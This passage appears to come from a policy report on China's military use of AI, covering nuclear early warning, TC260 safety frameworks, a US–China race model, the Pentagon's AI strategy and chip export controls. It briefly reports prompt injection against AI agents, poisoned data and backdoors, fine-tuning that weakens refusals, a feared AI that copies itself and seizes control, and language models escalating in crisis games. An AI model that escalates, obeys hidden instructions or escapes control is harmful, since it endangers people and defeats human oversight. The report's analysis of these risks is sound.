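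If the spot is a missile, somebody has to work out how many more there are and where they are going. AI could compare the satellite's data with radar and intelligence reports. Chen and Zhu thought better information might even calm governments that distrust each other, because they would have to guess less about each other's intentions. Other Chinese experts worry that an enemy, or a third party hoping to start a war, could plant a fake recording of a leader giving orders for an intelligence agency to find. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, warned that leaders might doubt an AI system in an emergency because they can't see how it reached its answer.

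Chinese scholars writing in 2021 also expected AI to plan responses to nuclear and non-nuclear threats and give commanders a choice among them. Such software would influence the decision even without making it, since a leader with four minutes to decide is unlikely to think of an option that isn't on the list. Language models tend to escalate in crisis games, which is a good reason not to use them for this, or at least to make sure the list always includes waiting.

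The proposals for communication are mostly defensive. AI could look for intruders in the network and find its weak points before an enemy does. Chinese authors also recommend backup links and a network layout that is hard for outsiders to map, neither of which needs AI. Some expect an endless contest in which each side's software finds holes in the other's systems and patches its own.

Chinese experts resist AI most in authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. Yuan found that their trust in it remains fairly low and that they insist on a central role for people. They warn of risks including errors that nobody can predict or explain, rushed leaders miscalculating, and escalation caused by corrupted data. Xi also supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons in a 2024 statement with President Biden. China's November 2025 white paper returned to a broader phrase, saying that "all relevant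 weapons systems" should be under human control. Saalman considers this less clear because it doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it could include them.

Targeting a city needs the least AI because a city doesn't move. AI would help more with targeting a moving ship or guiding a manoeuvring warhead past missile defences. Chinese experts expect an enemy to disguise its launchers or poison the training data.

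A person can therefore authorize the launch and still depend on machines for nearly everything he knows. Xi might see a screen that shows forty missiles, a confidence score of 97 per cent, three possible responses and a countdown, rather than the bright spot over Montana itself. Software could have set the threshold for the alarm, estimated the number of missiles and chosen the responses. He could refuse to launch, but he would have little basis for refusing unless somebody could give him evidence from another source. The purges have also left only one other member of the CMC to advise him.

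For this reason, SIPRI has argued that governments should go beyond keeping a human in the loop and limit how much AI, and which kinds, nuclear systems may use. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, though they have not formally committed to renouncing it. It is harder to say what they would have to give up in warning or assessment, where AI might also prevent mistakes.

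### One false alarm a year

Even a very accurate warning system will give mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Take a system, with invented numbers, that screens 10,000 events a year, such as fires, rocket launches and reflections. It mistakes a harmless event for an attack only once in 10,000 times, and it detects 99 per cent of real attacks. Suppose the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Then, on average:

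False alarms per year: 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1

True alarms per year: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099

Chance that an alarm is real: 0.00099 ÷ (1 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.001

Only about one in a thousand of this system's alarms is real. The system classifies harmless events correctly 99.99 per cent of the time, and a leader who heard that figure might conclude that an alarm was almost certainly real. An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis, but even if the yearly chance of an attack rose to 1 in 10, only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real.

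Even if AI cut false alarms to a tenth, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real in normal times. Engineers could reduce false alarms further by requiring stronger evidence before the system raises an alarm, but it would then miss more attacks. They can also measure false alarms more reliably than missed attacks. Harmless events happen every day, so engineers would soon learn the false-alarm rate, but they would have to estimate the 99 per cent detection rate from tests and simulations.

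A second, independent sensor makes a much bigger difference. If it is exactly as good as the first and the alarm sounds only when both agree, both will mistake the same harmless event for an attack once in 100 million events, or once in 10,000 years. The system will miss about 2 per cent of attacks instead of 1, but about 91 per cent of its alarms will be real.

All of this depends on the sensors making different mistakes. If the second sensor repeated one in a hundred of the first one's false alarms, the chance that a joint alarm was real would fall from 91 to about 9 per cent. Two programs trained on the same simulated attacks might easily repeat each other's false alarms that often. A heat-detecting satellite and a radar are a better pair, because sunlight on a cloud can fool the satellite but not the radar.

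In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radar did not confirm the attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably caused the alarm.

Radar confirmation takes time because a ground radar can't detect a distant missile until it climbs above the horizon. If China can raise an alert within three to four minutes, the alert probably comes from satellites alone. Waiting for radar would give China more certainty but less time to launch. AI can analyse the signals faster, but China would still have to wait for the missile to rise above the radar's horizon.

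### What China has put into service

Saalman's survey is the most detailed public attempt to list the Chinese systems involved, though its chapter on China is more cautious than its summary. In the summary, she writes that China "has integrated" functions such as precision guidance and decision-making into the DF-26, hypersonic gliders, early-warning platforms and two bombers. In the chapter, she writes that AI "has the potential" to improve missile guidance, that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion", and that the long-range DF-27 is a "prime candidate". She found no Chinese discussion of AI in the missiles that China's submarines carry.

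Some of her examples have firmer evidence. In November 2020 the PLA reportedly bought an AI-based platform that detects cyber threats. Researchers at its Air Force Early Warning Academy have reportedly used AI to predict the path of hypersonic missiles, which are hard to track because they can turn in flight. The academy that designs China's nuclear warheads has published work on generative AI and on simulating the debris from very fast collisions. None of these examples shows that AI helps China's leaders decide whether they are under attack. The survey's list of nuclear-related systems also includes many that might find or attack nuclear weapons, such as surveillance drones and uncrewed boats. That is sensible in a study of nuclear risk, but such a long list can make China's nuclear command look more automated than the evidence shows.

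Yuan acknowledges that public information on AI in China's nuclear forces is "hard to come by". He reports some agreement among Chinese experts that no nuclear power clearly intends to apply AI to the weapons themselves, but writes that the major powers are pursuing it in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) because each assumes the others are. These claims can both be true because NC3 includes satellites and data processing as well as the launch order. SIPRI (2024) says technical and logistical obstacles may slow the spread of AI in nuclear forces.

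The United States and the Soviet Union could both launch on warning during the Cold War, long before modern machine learning, so China's reported progress towards doing the same is not evidence that its nuclear forces use AI. That progress does make AI more attractive. Screening satellite data is probably the most likely first use, because the PLA already wants AI to do similar work for its conventional forces.

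## Do military risks shape China's AI safety policy?

Military risks have had little visible influence on China's published AI safety rules. The rules that companies must obey mostly concern the content chatbots produce for the public. A broader set of guidelines covers dangers that would also matter in battle, such as poisoned training data and loss of human control, but it is meant for civilian developers and users. If the PLA has similar rules for its own AI, it keeps them secret.

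China's civilian AI policy probably affects the military more than the military affects it. PLA units run language models from civilian companies, and the state's tests influence how those companies train their models.

### What the documents cover

The earliest of the main documents, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is addressed to foreign governments. In its only sentence on military AI, China asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" to developing and using the technology. Elsewhere, China asks research organisations to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The document doesn't define human control or assign anyone to check for it. It is a proposal, so it doesn't bind the PLA or anyone else.

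TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), a much longer document, followed in September 2024. TC260 drafts many of China's technical standards for AI and sits under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The framework's list of risks includes many of the faults that worry PLA writers, such as hallucinations, adversarial samples, hidden backdoors and answers that nobody can explain.

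The framework also warns that AI could make it much easier for people without expertise to build missiles or nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It mentions AI-designed cyber weapons, and "cognitive warfare" through fake news and automated social media accounts. The last risk it lists is that a future AI might copy itself, gather resources and try to seize control from people. In every case the danger comes from criminals, hostile states or the AI itself, and the framework does not mention China's own armed forces.

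Its best advice for a command post is in a section for government departments and operators of critical infrastructure. Those users should keep AI under human authorization and "avoid complete reliance on AI for decision making". They should record each time somebody rejects the software's decision, study the disagreements, and be able to switch quickly to human methods after an accident. Such records would help an army detect automation bias. If a brigade's officers accepted all 500 targets their software suggested during a month of exercises, their commander would have good reason to ask whether they were checking any of them.

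The measures in China's AI Safety Governance Framework are recommendations, and the People's Liberation Army answers to the Central Military Commission, not to a government ministry. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies, classes the framework as applying mainly to the private sector.

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, moved loss of control from the end of the list of risks to the top of a new appendix on trustworthy AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes the main sentence, which calls for a system of human control "at critical stages" so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the drafters suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a commentary cited by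 China Daily that the aim was to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival.

The drafters were presumably thinking of software in data centres, where an operator can always cut the power. The wording would also fit an armed drone, but a stop button works on a drone only while the radio link is working.

The new version also has five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from Europe's standards office in China, the grade depends on what the AI does, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Regulators in each sector are supposed to adapt the scale to their own field. The PLA would have to change it considerably, because software that identifies targets for a single warship would score low on how widely people use it, yet one mistake could start a war. There is no public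 sign that the CMC has made its own version of the scale.

Version 2.0 isn't binding either, but such guidance can quickly turn into standards. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force.

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI, under which the state will support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is very general and does not mention weapons. Under the same law, the Central Military Commission makes separate rules for the security of military networks, and the Data Security Law of 2021 has a similar clause for military data. The two laws that could most easily have applied civilian standards to the PLA's AI therefore leave much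 of its regulation to the PLA's own leadership.

### Four bureaucracies

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) supervises companies and online content. It can make a developer change a chatbot's answers or take the chatbot offline, but it can't order a missile brigade to retest its software.

The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad. Its arms control department, which handles nuclear weapons and missiles, is also formally responsible for AI, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. China's disarmament ambassador states official policy when he says at the United Nations that weapons should stay under human control, but he has no authority over the officers who would have to apply that policy.

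The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence agency. It hunts foreign spies and watches for threats to the Party's rule, and its warnings about AI tend to be about how foreigners might use it.

The CMC oversees everything the PLA builds, buys and uses, and it publishes very little. A CMC regulation on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022. According to state media, it covers performance, trials under realistic combat conditions, and checks on equipment already in service. The full text isn't public, so outsiders don't know what error rate the PLA allows or whether anyone must repeat the tests after engineers retrain the software. The United States also divides AI policy among several agencies, but the Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, so outsiders can at least compare its rules with its conduct.

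Only Xi has authority over all four bureaucracies, so civilian regulators would probably learn a safety lesson from a military accident only if somebody at the top passed it on. The PLA might find it just as hard to learn what civilians had discovered about a faulty model. The two sides may have private channels, and military-civil fusion gives them plenty of reasons to talk, though mostly about acquiring technology.

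### The spy chief's list

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. Bloomberg considered it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses AI's dangers (*China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026).

Chen listed six risks, starting with political security. He feared that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and turn people against the Party. On cyberattacks, he cited two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which attack and defence are automatic and AI fights AI, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. The next three risks were Chinese users leaking secrets through foreign AI products, countries using their technological lead to hold others back,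 and strain on social governance, where he complained that laws often lag behind the technology.

Chen's sixth risk was that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle". The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao quotes him as arguing that whoever uses algorithms to sense more finely, judge more accurately and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. His example was the American and Israeli war with Iran, in which he thought AI had gone from a supporting role to a key one.

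In this passage, Chen fears that China's enemies will have better AI, which is a different problem from an accident. A false report from the same war, about a Chinese ship's cargo, is a good example of an accident, but CNN did not reveal that story until five days after his article came out.

Chen proposed remedies that suit a contest between states: full Party leadership, a platform for supervising AI, and more research on chips and basic software. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that he justified tighter Party control partly by the need to compete militarily with countries such as the United States. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) translates a passage in which he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". He doesn't appear to have thought that safety might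 require China to slow down, and he did not mention the American AI executives who were calling for a slower pace that same weekend.

The article appeared eleven days before Xi was due to meet President Trump in Washington. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thought Chen was drawing a red line before the talks and that Beijing was treating AI safety as a matter of rivalry. That reading seems right for Chen, whose job is to look for foreign threats. But he does not command the PLA, so his article is weaker evidence of how its officers see the danger.

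### How civilian rules reach the army

China's main binding rules for chatbots, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. The rules therefore cover DeepSeek's public chatbot but not a PLA unit that runs DeepSeek's model on its own closed network.

If a public chatbot could influence opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment. In February 2024, TC260 described this assessment in a technical document, which a national standard largely replaced in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Assessors who check answers by hand sample at least 1,000, and at least 90 per cent of these must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions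 that it ought to refuse.

Of the 31 risks, eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the system, and nine concern discrimination. Only two are about wrong or useless answers, and they apply to services that need high reliability, such as medical advice. A model could pass checks for all 31 risks without being tested on whether it can tell a missile launcher from a bus, or whether it can do so while an enemy feeds it false reports.

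Civilian testing can still improve military systems. If a company finds and repairs a backdoor or poisoned data in its model, a PLA unit that later downloads the model gets the repaired version. A fault the company misses may spread to every system built on the model. TC260 listed this danger in 2024, and version 2.0 of the framework gives it more space because so many developers now build on open models. Version 2.0 proposes strengthening "the assessment of security flaws propagation", a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

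In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. The center belongs to a rival government, and DeepSeek has since released newer models. If the fault persists, it is a serious problem for the PLA, because an enemy could hide instructions on the foreign websites that an AI tool turns into intelligence briefings.

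Some civilian safeguards are separate from the model. A provider can pass the assessment partly by adding filters that check each question and answer, but a military unit that downloads only the model doesn't get those filters. Other safeguards make the model less useful to soldiers. TC260 told developers to exclude sensitive data about missiles and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. If developers comply, an officer who asks about missiles will get a poor answer or a refusal.

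PLA engineers can solve this by training the model further on their own data, but the extra training can cause new faults. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that it can weaken a model's refusals even when the new examples are harmless. An army may not mind losing the refusals, but it should be concerned that the civilian test results no longer apply to the retrained model.

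Political training could also distort military advice. If an officer asked how people in Taiwan would react to a blockade, a model that had learned to give only the Party's view might answer that most would welcome unification, which would be a serious mistake in planning. No public test has shown that a PLA system does this, and military engineers could retrain one that did. But they would first have to notice the distortion, then be willing to tell their superiors that the politically approved answer was wrong.

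Nouwens suggests using China's civilian decision-making AI as a rough measure of how soon the PLA could have something similar for command. This is a reasonable way to estimate capability, since the talent and much of the software are the same. It would be a poor guide to reliability, because civilian systems don't face an enemy who jams sensors and uses decoys.

### Fear of accidents

Outside observers explain Chinese talk of AI safety in three main ways. Some believe that officials really fear accidents and therefore hold back weapons. Others think the talk is a diplomatic tool against American advantage. Still others think "safety" mainly means the Party's control. A government can have all three motives, but each gives reason to expect different rules, purchases and uses of weapons.

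China's fear of military AI may be real, since its military is discussing the risks in its own newspaper. Xie Siqiang, of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, warned in *PLA Daily* on 15 September 2026 that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgement and that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. In December the newspaper said that human judgement remains irreplaceable in war, partly because people bear the final responsibility. Its readers include many of the officers who will have to work with the software. A leadership that demands strict obedience also has a particular reason to dislike weapons that act without orders.

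Some of China's conduct is consistent with the view that military risks shape its AI safety policy. Norinco says a person gives the order to fire in its strike system. Xi has endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that ordinary PLA units let AI choose their targets.

It is harder to show that fear of military risks has restrained the PLA's use of AI. The published safety rules don't apply to the PLA. Public accounts of its tenders cover functions, prices and deadlines, but contain little about what error rate a buyer would accept or whether a person must approve an attack. Many projects had short deadlines that left time to build a prototype but not to test it in different seasons and against a determined enemy. The PLA was quick to request DeepSeek, but this is only weak evidence of haste, because many of the requests were for office work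 and a faulty prototype in a laboratory harms nobody.

The absence of autonomous targeting is also ambiguous, because the PLA may be holding back a system that works or may not have one that works well enough. If commanders had kept a weapon out of service or on a manual setting for fear of an accident, even after it passed its technical trials, that would be good evidence of restraint, but no such case is public.

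A writer in PLA Daily (2020) argued that no major power would dare fall behind, so states would take seemingly very risky steps to gain a strategic advantage. He called this a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does what seems best for itself and both end up worse off. Officers who accept his argument could sincerely worry about a weapon and still want to deploy it.

### A diplomatic tool

China has good reasons to promote AI safety even if it expects no accidents. If its leaders think the United States is ahead in military AI, they benefit from any limit that slows American development. They benefit even more from a definition of safety that counts American export controls as a danger.

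The Chinese documents treat foreign restrictions on China's access to AI technology as a safety risk. TC260 listed export restrictions by "certain countries" among the risks of AI because they can interrupt supplies of chips and software. Chen's fourth risk was similar. The Global AI Governance Initiative objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI and to "unilateral coercive measures", and gave these objections more space than military AI. Under these definitions, lifting the US ban on selling advanced chips to China would make AI safer, although some of the chips might go to the PLA.

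Much of the military commentary is also useful diplomatically. Xie wrote his article for the opening of the Xiangshan Forum, the security conference in Beijing where the PLA hosts foreign officials. He followed one sentence on the dangers with a paragraph praising China as a responsible major country and promoting its plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Jiang Bin, the defence ministry spokesman, gave his March 2026 warning about algorithms in response to a question about American demands that technology companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI.

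China's conduct on disinformation makes this explanation more convincing. In the 2023 initiative, China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or spread disinformation. Yet the PLA's requests in 2023 and 2024 included the multilingual deepfake system. The request suggests that the unit did not feel bound by what the diplomats had written, though the PLA might want fakes for training its own troops.

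Diplomacy is a much weaker explanation for the domestic guidelines. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly a guide for Chinese officials and companies, rather than a document for foreigners. It has an official English translation, and its drafters linked it to the global initiative. But the CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, and at the UN meetings a week later China presented a different proposal, about spreading AI through the economy. The standards that followed the first version also support this conclusion.

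Chinese diplomats are right that military AI could cause a miscalculation, whether or not they also hope to embarrass the United States by saying so.

### Keeping the Party in command

The Party has said since Mao's time that it commands the military. In the PLA's larger units, a Party committee makes the important decisions, with the commander and a political commissar sharing responsibility. In an emergency, the commander may act first and report to the committee later. If AI makes every decision urgent, commanders could come to act first as a matter of routine, and the committee would lose much of its influence.

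From this point of view, an AI is dangerous if it weakens the chain of command. A swarm that changes its own plan is a problem even if the new plan is better. A deepfake of Xi is also a problem. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Infobae that Beijing worries about a faked announcement spreading quickly and causing chaos, and a faked order to troops could be worse.

An AI that sends information straight to the top has the opposite effect. After the purges, Xi has reason to wonder what his remaining officers are hiding. A system that collected data directly from ships, radars and fuel depots would let him check their reports. If it could also draft plans, he would depend less on their advice. This fits Nouwens's suggestion that the leadership might use AI command to get around disloyal officers. The theory explains why the PLA both praises human control and wants a "battle brain",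 since the control that matters most is Xi's.

The published rules are the strongest evidence that concern for Party control is the main driver of China's AI safety policy. Sheehan and Singer found that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI regulations. The current five-year plan also doesn't mention testing AI weapons, which supports the same explanation. Party control isn't regulators' only concern, because version 2.0 of the framework places more emphasis on weapons knowledge and runaway AI, though those parts are still nonbinding guidance.

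Procurement records reveal less about the PLA's trust in its officers. CSET's researchers linked the PLA's interest in decision-support systems to distrust of officers' judgement, which is different from distrust of their loyalty. No buyer would mention the latter in a public tender. An army with slow, overworked staffs would also ask for this software, so the requests alone don't establish either kind of distrust.

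The theory also risks being untestable, because it can say the PLA protects the Party whether it keeps people in charge or replaces them with machines. To be testable, it has to predict which jobs the PLA will automate. Generals who run large operations could defy Xi, while a lieutenant poses little political threat, so a leader chiefly worried about loyalty should automate the generals' work first. The Academy of Military Sciences paper that divided command into three levels proposed the reverse, with AI taking most authority in small tactical fights. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since officers are unlikely to recommend their own replacement and Xi does not have to follow their advice.

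AI would in any case be an unreliable way to deal with disloyal officers, because it could learn from their false reports. The Foreign Policy Research Institute fears that this would lead Xi to overestimate his chances in a war over Taiwan, much as Russia's leaders misjudged Ukraine, though its article cites few sources. Sensors could directly measure some things, such as how much fuel a depot holds, but Xi would still need an honest officer to tell him whether a brigade will fight well. He would also have to trust the engineers who choose the training data and decide what appears on his screen.

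## Does competition with the United States make either side less careful?

Testing takes time, and a rival can use that time to get ahead. This is a case of the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other's response may leave both worse off. The Pentagon has openly decided to accept more technical risk to move faster. China's leaders also want speed, but they have not said what they would give up for it.

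### A game with two states

Suppose China and the United States each choose to develop military AI either carefully or fast. A careful state tests every system thoroughly before troops get it, and a fast state skips some of the tests. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. China's score comes first in each pair.

| | United States careful | United States fast |
|---|---|---|
| **China careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 3.5 |
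| **China fast** | 3.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Speed also causes accidents, so subtract a cost, *c*, from the score of any state that goes fast.

If accidents do no harm (*c* = 0), both states go fast. If the United States is careful, China gets 3.5 by going fast and 3 by being careful. If the United States goes fast, China gets 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. China therefore does better by going fast in either case, and the same is true of the United States. Each ends up with 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful. This is the "prisoner's dilemma" that the writer in *PLA Daily* described in 2020.

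At *c* = 0.75, each side's best choice depends on what the other does. If the United States is careful, China gets 3 from care and 2.75 from speed. If the United States is fast, China gets 1 from care and 1.25 from speed. Each state should therefore be careful if it trusts the other to be careful, and fast if it doesn't. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task.

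When *c* = 1.5, moving fast gives China a payoff of 2 if its rival is careful and 0.5 if its rival is fast. Being careful gives it 3 and 1 respectively, so China does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

The changes come at *c* = 0.5 and *c* = 1. Between those values, the worse a state thinks accidents are, the less it needs to trust its rival before it should be careful. At *c* = 0.75, China should be careful if it thinks the United States is more than 50 per cent likely to be careful. The threshold is 80 per cent at *c* = 0.6 and 20 per cent at *c* = 0.9. A government that learns more about how its own weapons fail may therefore become more careful even if its rival does nothing to reassure it.

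Leaders decide whether to rush based on the harm they expect, and their estimate may be wrong. If the true harm is 1.5 but both governments believe it is 0.25, both will rush and end up with payoffs of 0.5 each instead of 3.

The model leaves out a lot. The two states choose only once, whereas real governments can reward or punish each other over many years. Each is harmed only by its own accidents, though a stray drone could start a war that hurts both. Being careful always slows a state down in the model, but in practice an early test can save a year of repairs. The scores are the same for both sides, even though the PLA thinks it is behind. The model also treats each country as a single player, when officers, ministries and companies all have their own deadlines.

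It is also hard to tell whether a rival is being careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Satellites that can photograph a new missile silo can't show whether a laboratory skipped trials.

### Each side thinks the other is fast

CSET reviewed 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020 on AI and future weapons. The Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI compared with what public sources showed. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of what the United States would spend and deploy. CSET compared this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

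The Chinese experts often cited the supposed gap as a reason to speed up research and investment in AI weapons. Some of them worked in laboratories that would benefit from the money. Their articles predate the war in Iran, which has given Chinese readers much better evidence of what American forces can do with AI.

American intelligence agencies worry that China is catching up. In their March 2026 threat assessment, they called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it was "driving AI adoption at scale" with its talent, data and government funding. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) adds that the agencies saw "robust progress" by other powers as a challenge to American advantages. Much of this concerns the whole economy, and a country can adopt AI faster in its factories than in its army. The assessment is therefore poor evidence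 that the PLA is rushing weapons into service. The agencies also warned that autonomous weapons need careful engineering before armed forces deploy them widely.

Under the trust dilemma, a state can rush just because it believes its rival is moving fast, even if that belief is false at first. The rival sees this and responds. A state can test its belief by slowing down first, but CSET was unsure whether China would hold back in return.

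### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which he followed with a speech on 12 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, calls this an agenda for "wartime speed". The strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) opens under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance".

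Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) lists the strategy's aims, which include getting units to experiment with AI models and removing bureaucratic obstacles to using them. Hegseth also named seven projects to set the pace for the department, including Swarm Forge and Agent Network. AFCEA, an American association for military communications, reports that each project will have one accountable leader and an aggressive timeline, and that failure is supposed to speed up learning.

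Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes the strategy, which calls for the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its users intend. In the terms of the game, the Pentagon has judged that *c* is smaller than the loss from falling behind. The strategy also covers the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to destroying it, so the Pentagon is accepting this risk beyond office software.

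This is the clearest public statement by either government that it will accept some loss of reliability for speed, but it doesn't show that anyone has skipped a test. Whether the Pentagon has become less careful depends on which bureaucratic obstacles it removes, since they may include safety trials as well as forms that wait six months for a signature without making anything safer. A project that fails quickly in a laboratory also teaches its engineers something before the weapon reaches a battlefield.

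### Thirteen thousand targets

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, seven weeks after the strategy was issued. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces chose targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture. It identifies targets, finds the unit best placed to strike each one, and proposes a line of attack and a weapon.

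From late 2024 Maven also used Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Commanders could, for example, ask for a list of missile batteries ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

According to the White House, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Officers were supposed to review every target before a strike. If each review took one officer an hour, a day's targets would require about 43 officers working eight-hour shifts, which the US military could easily manage. The pace alone therefore doesn't prove that the reviews were careless, but an officer whose software produces a new list within minutes may feel pressure to keep up.

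On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that American maps had not recorded the change, and that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. American officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and Klare considers AI's role unclear. Both explanations could be partly right, because software can pass on an old map's mistake faster than people can check the map.

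The war is weak evidence that competition with China made American forces careless, since they would have wanted to hit Iran's missiles quickly whether or not China had any AI. The war may influence China's choices more. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used it as his example of AI's key role in combat. If PLA officers conclude that fast targeting won the opening battles, they will want it too, and they will find it easier to copy the number of targets hit than the checks behind those strikes.

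The Pentagon also barred Anthropic, one of its suppliers, from serving the military because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to take Anthropic's place. Other AI companies now know that they can lose a customer by insisting on limits.

In March, Jiang Bin of China's defence ministry warned about algorithms in response to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted access to American companies' AI. The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms* reports that he opposed using AI to seek absolute military dominance. He called for "human primacy" in military operations and warned of a future like that of *The Terminator*, in which machines turn on people. He also said China was ready to develop rules with other countries through the United Nations.

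Jiang had a point, because the conditions a company sets are one of the few limits on military AI that outsiders can see. But a Chinese company would find it much harder to publicly disagree with the PLA. PLA units can also download DeepSeek or Qwen without asking the developer, and in the reported remarks Jiang did not say what limits they then follow.

### The military case for chip controls

The United States also tries to slow the PLA, mainly by restricting its access to chips. Training a large AI model can take thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs many of the best. On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, introduced broad controls. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says the controls restrict exports that would advance China's "military modernization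 and surveillance efforts". In a later announcement, BIS called advanced chips "critical for military advantage". In December 2024, it restricted dealings with another 140 organisations and tightened the controls on chips that China could use in advanced weapons and AI, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*.

Supporters of the controls argue that nobody can separate civilian chips from military ones. A chip that trains a shopping assistant can also train software to recognise warships, and China's policy of military-civil fusion is meant to move such technology into the armed forces. The PLA's own notices support this argument, since its units have asked hundreds of times for advanced American-designed hardware. Chinese experts in CSET's earlier sample also named the shortage of high-end processors as one of their main obstacles.

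Until November 2026 the controls had a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them over the internet from a data centre in another country. On 16 November BIS released a rule to close the gap. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is what the Trump administration now calls AI.

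The rule can cover even chips already installed in a data centre if the centre starts serving such a customer. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that dealers will divert them to China. It was due to take effect on 19 November. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) points out that the rule is not a complete ban, because officials will consider applications case by case.

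According to BIS (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a broader aim from the rule's text, to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to "train advanced SI models". The limit is the same for an online shop as for a missile designer. It would also miss some military work. The PLA laboratory that wanted sixteen Nvidia chips in May 2025 could rent that much computing power and stay far below the limit.

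### Is security a pretext?

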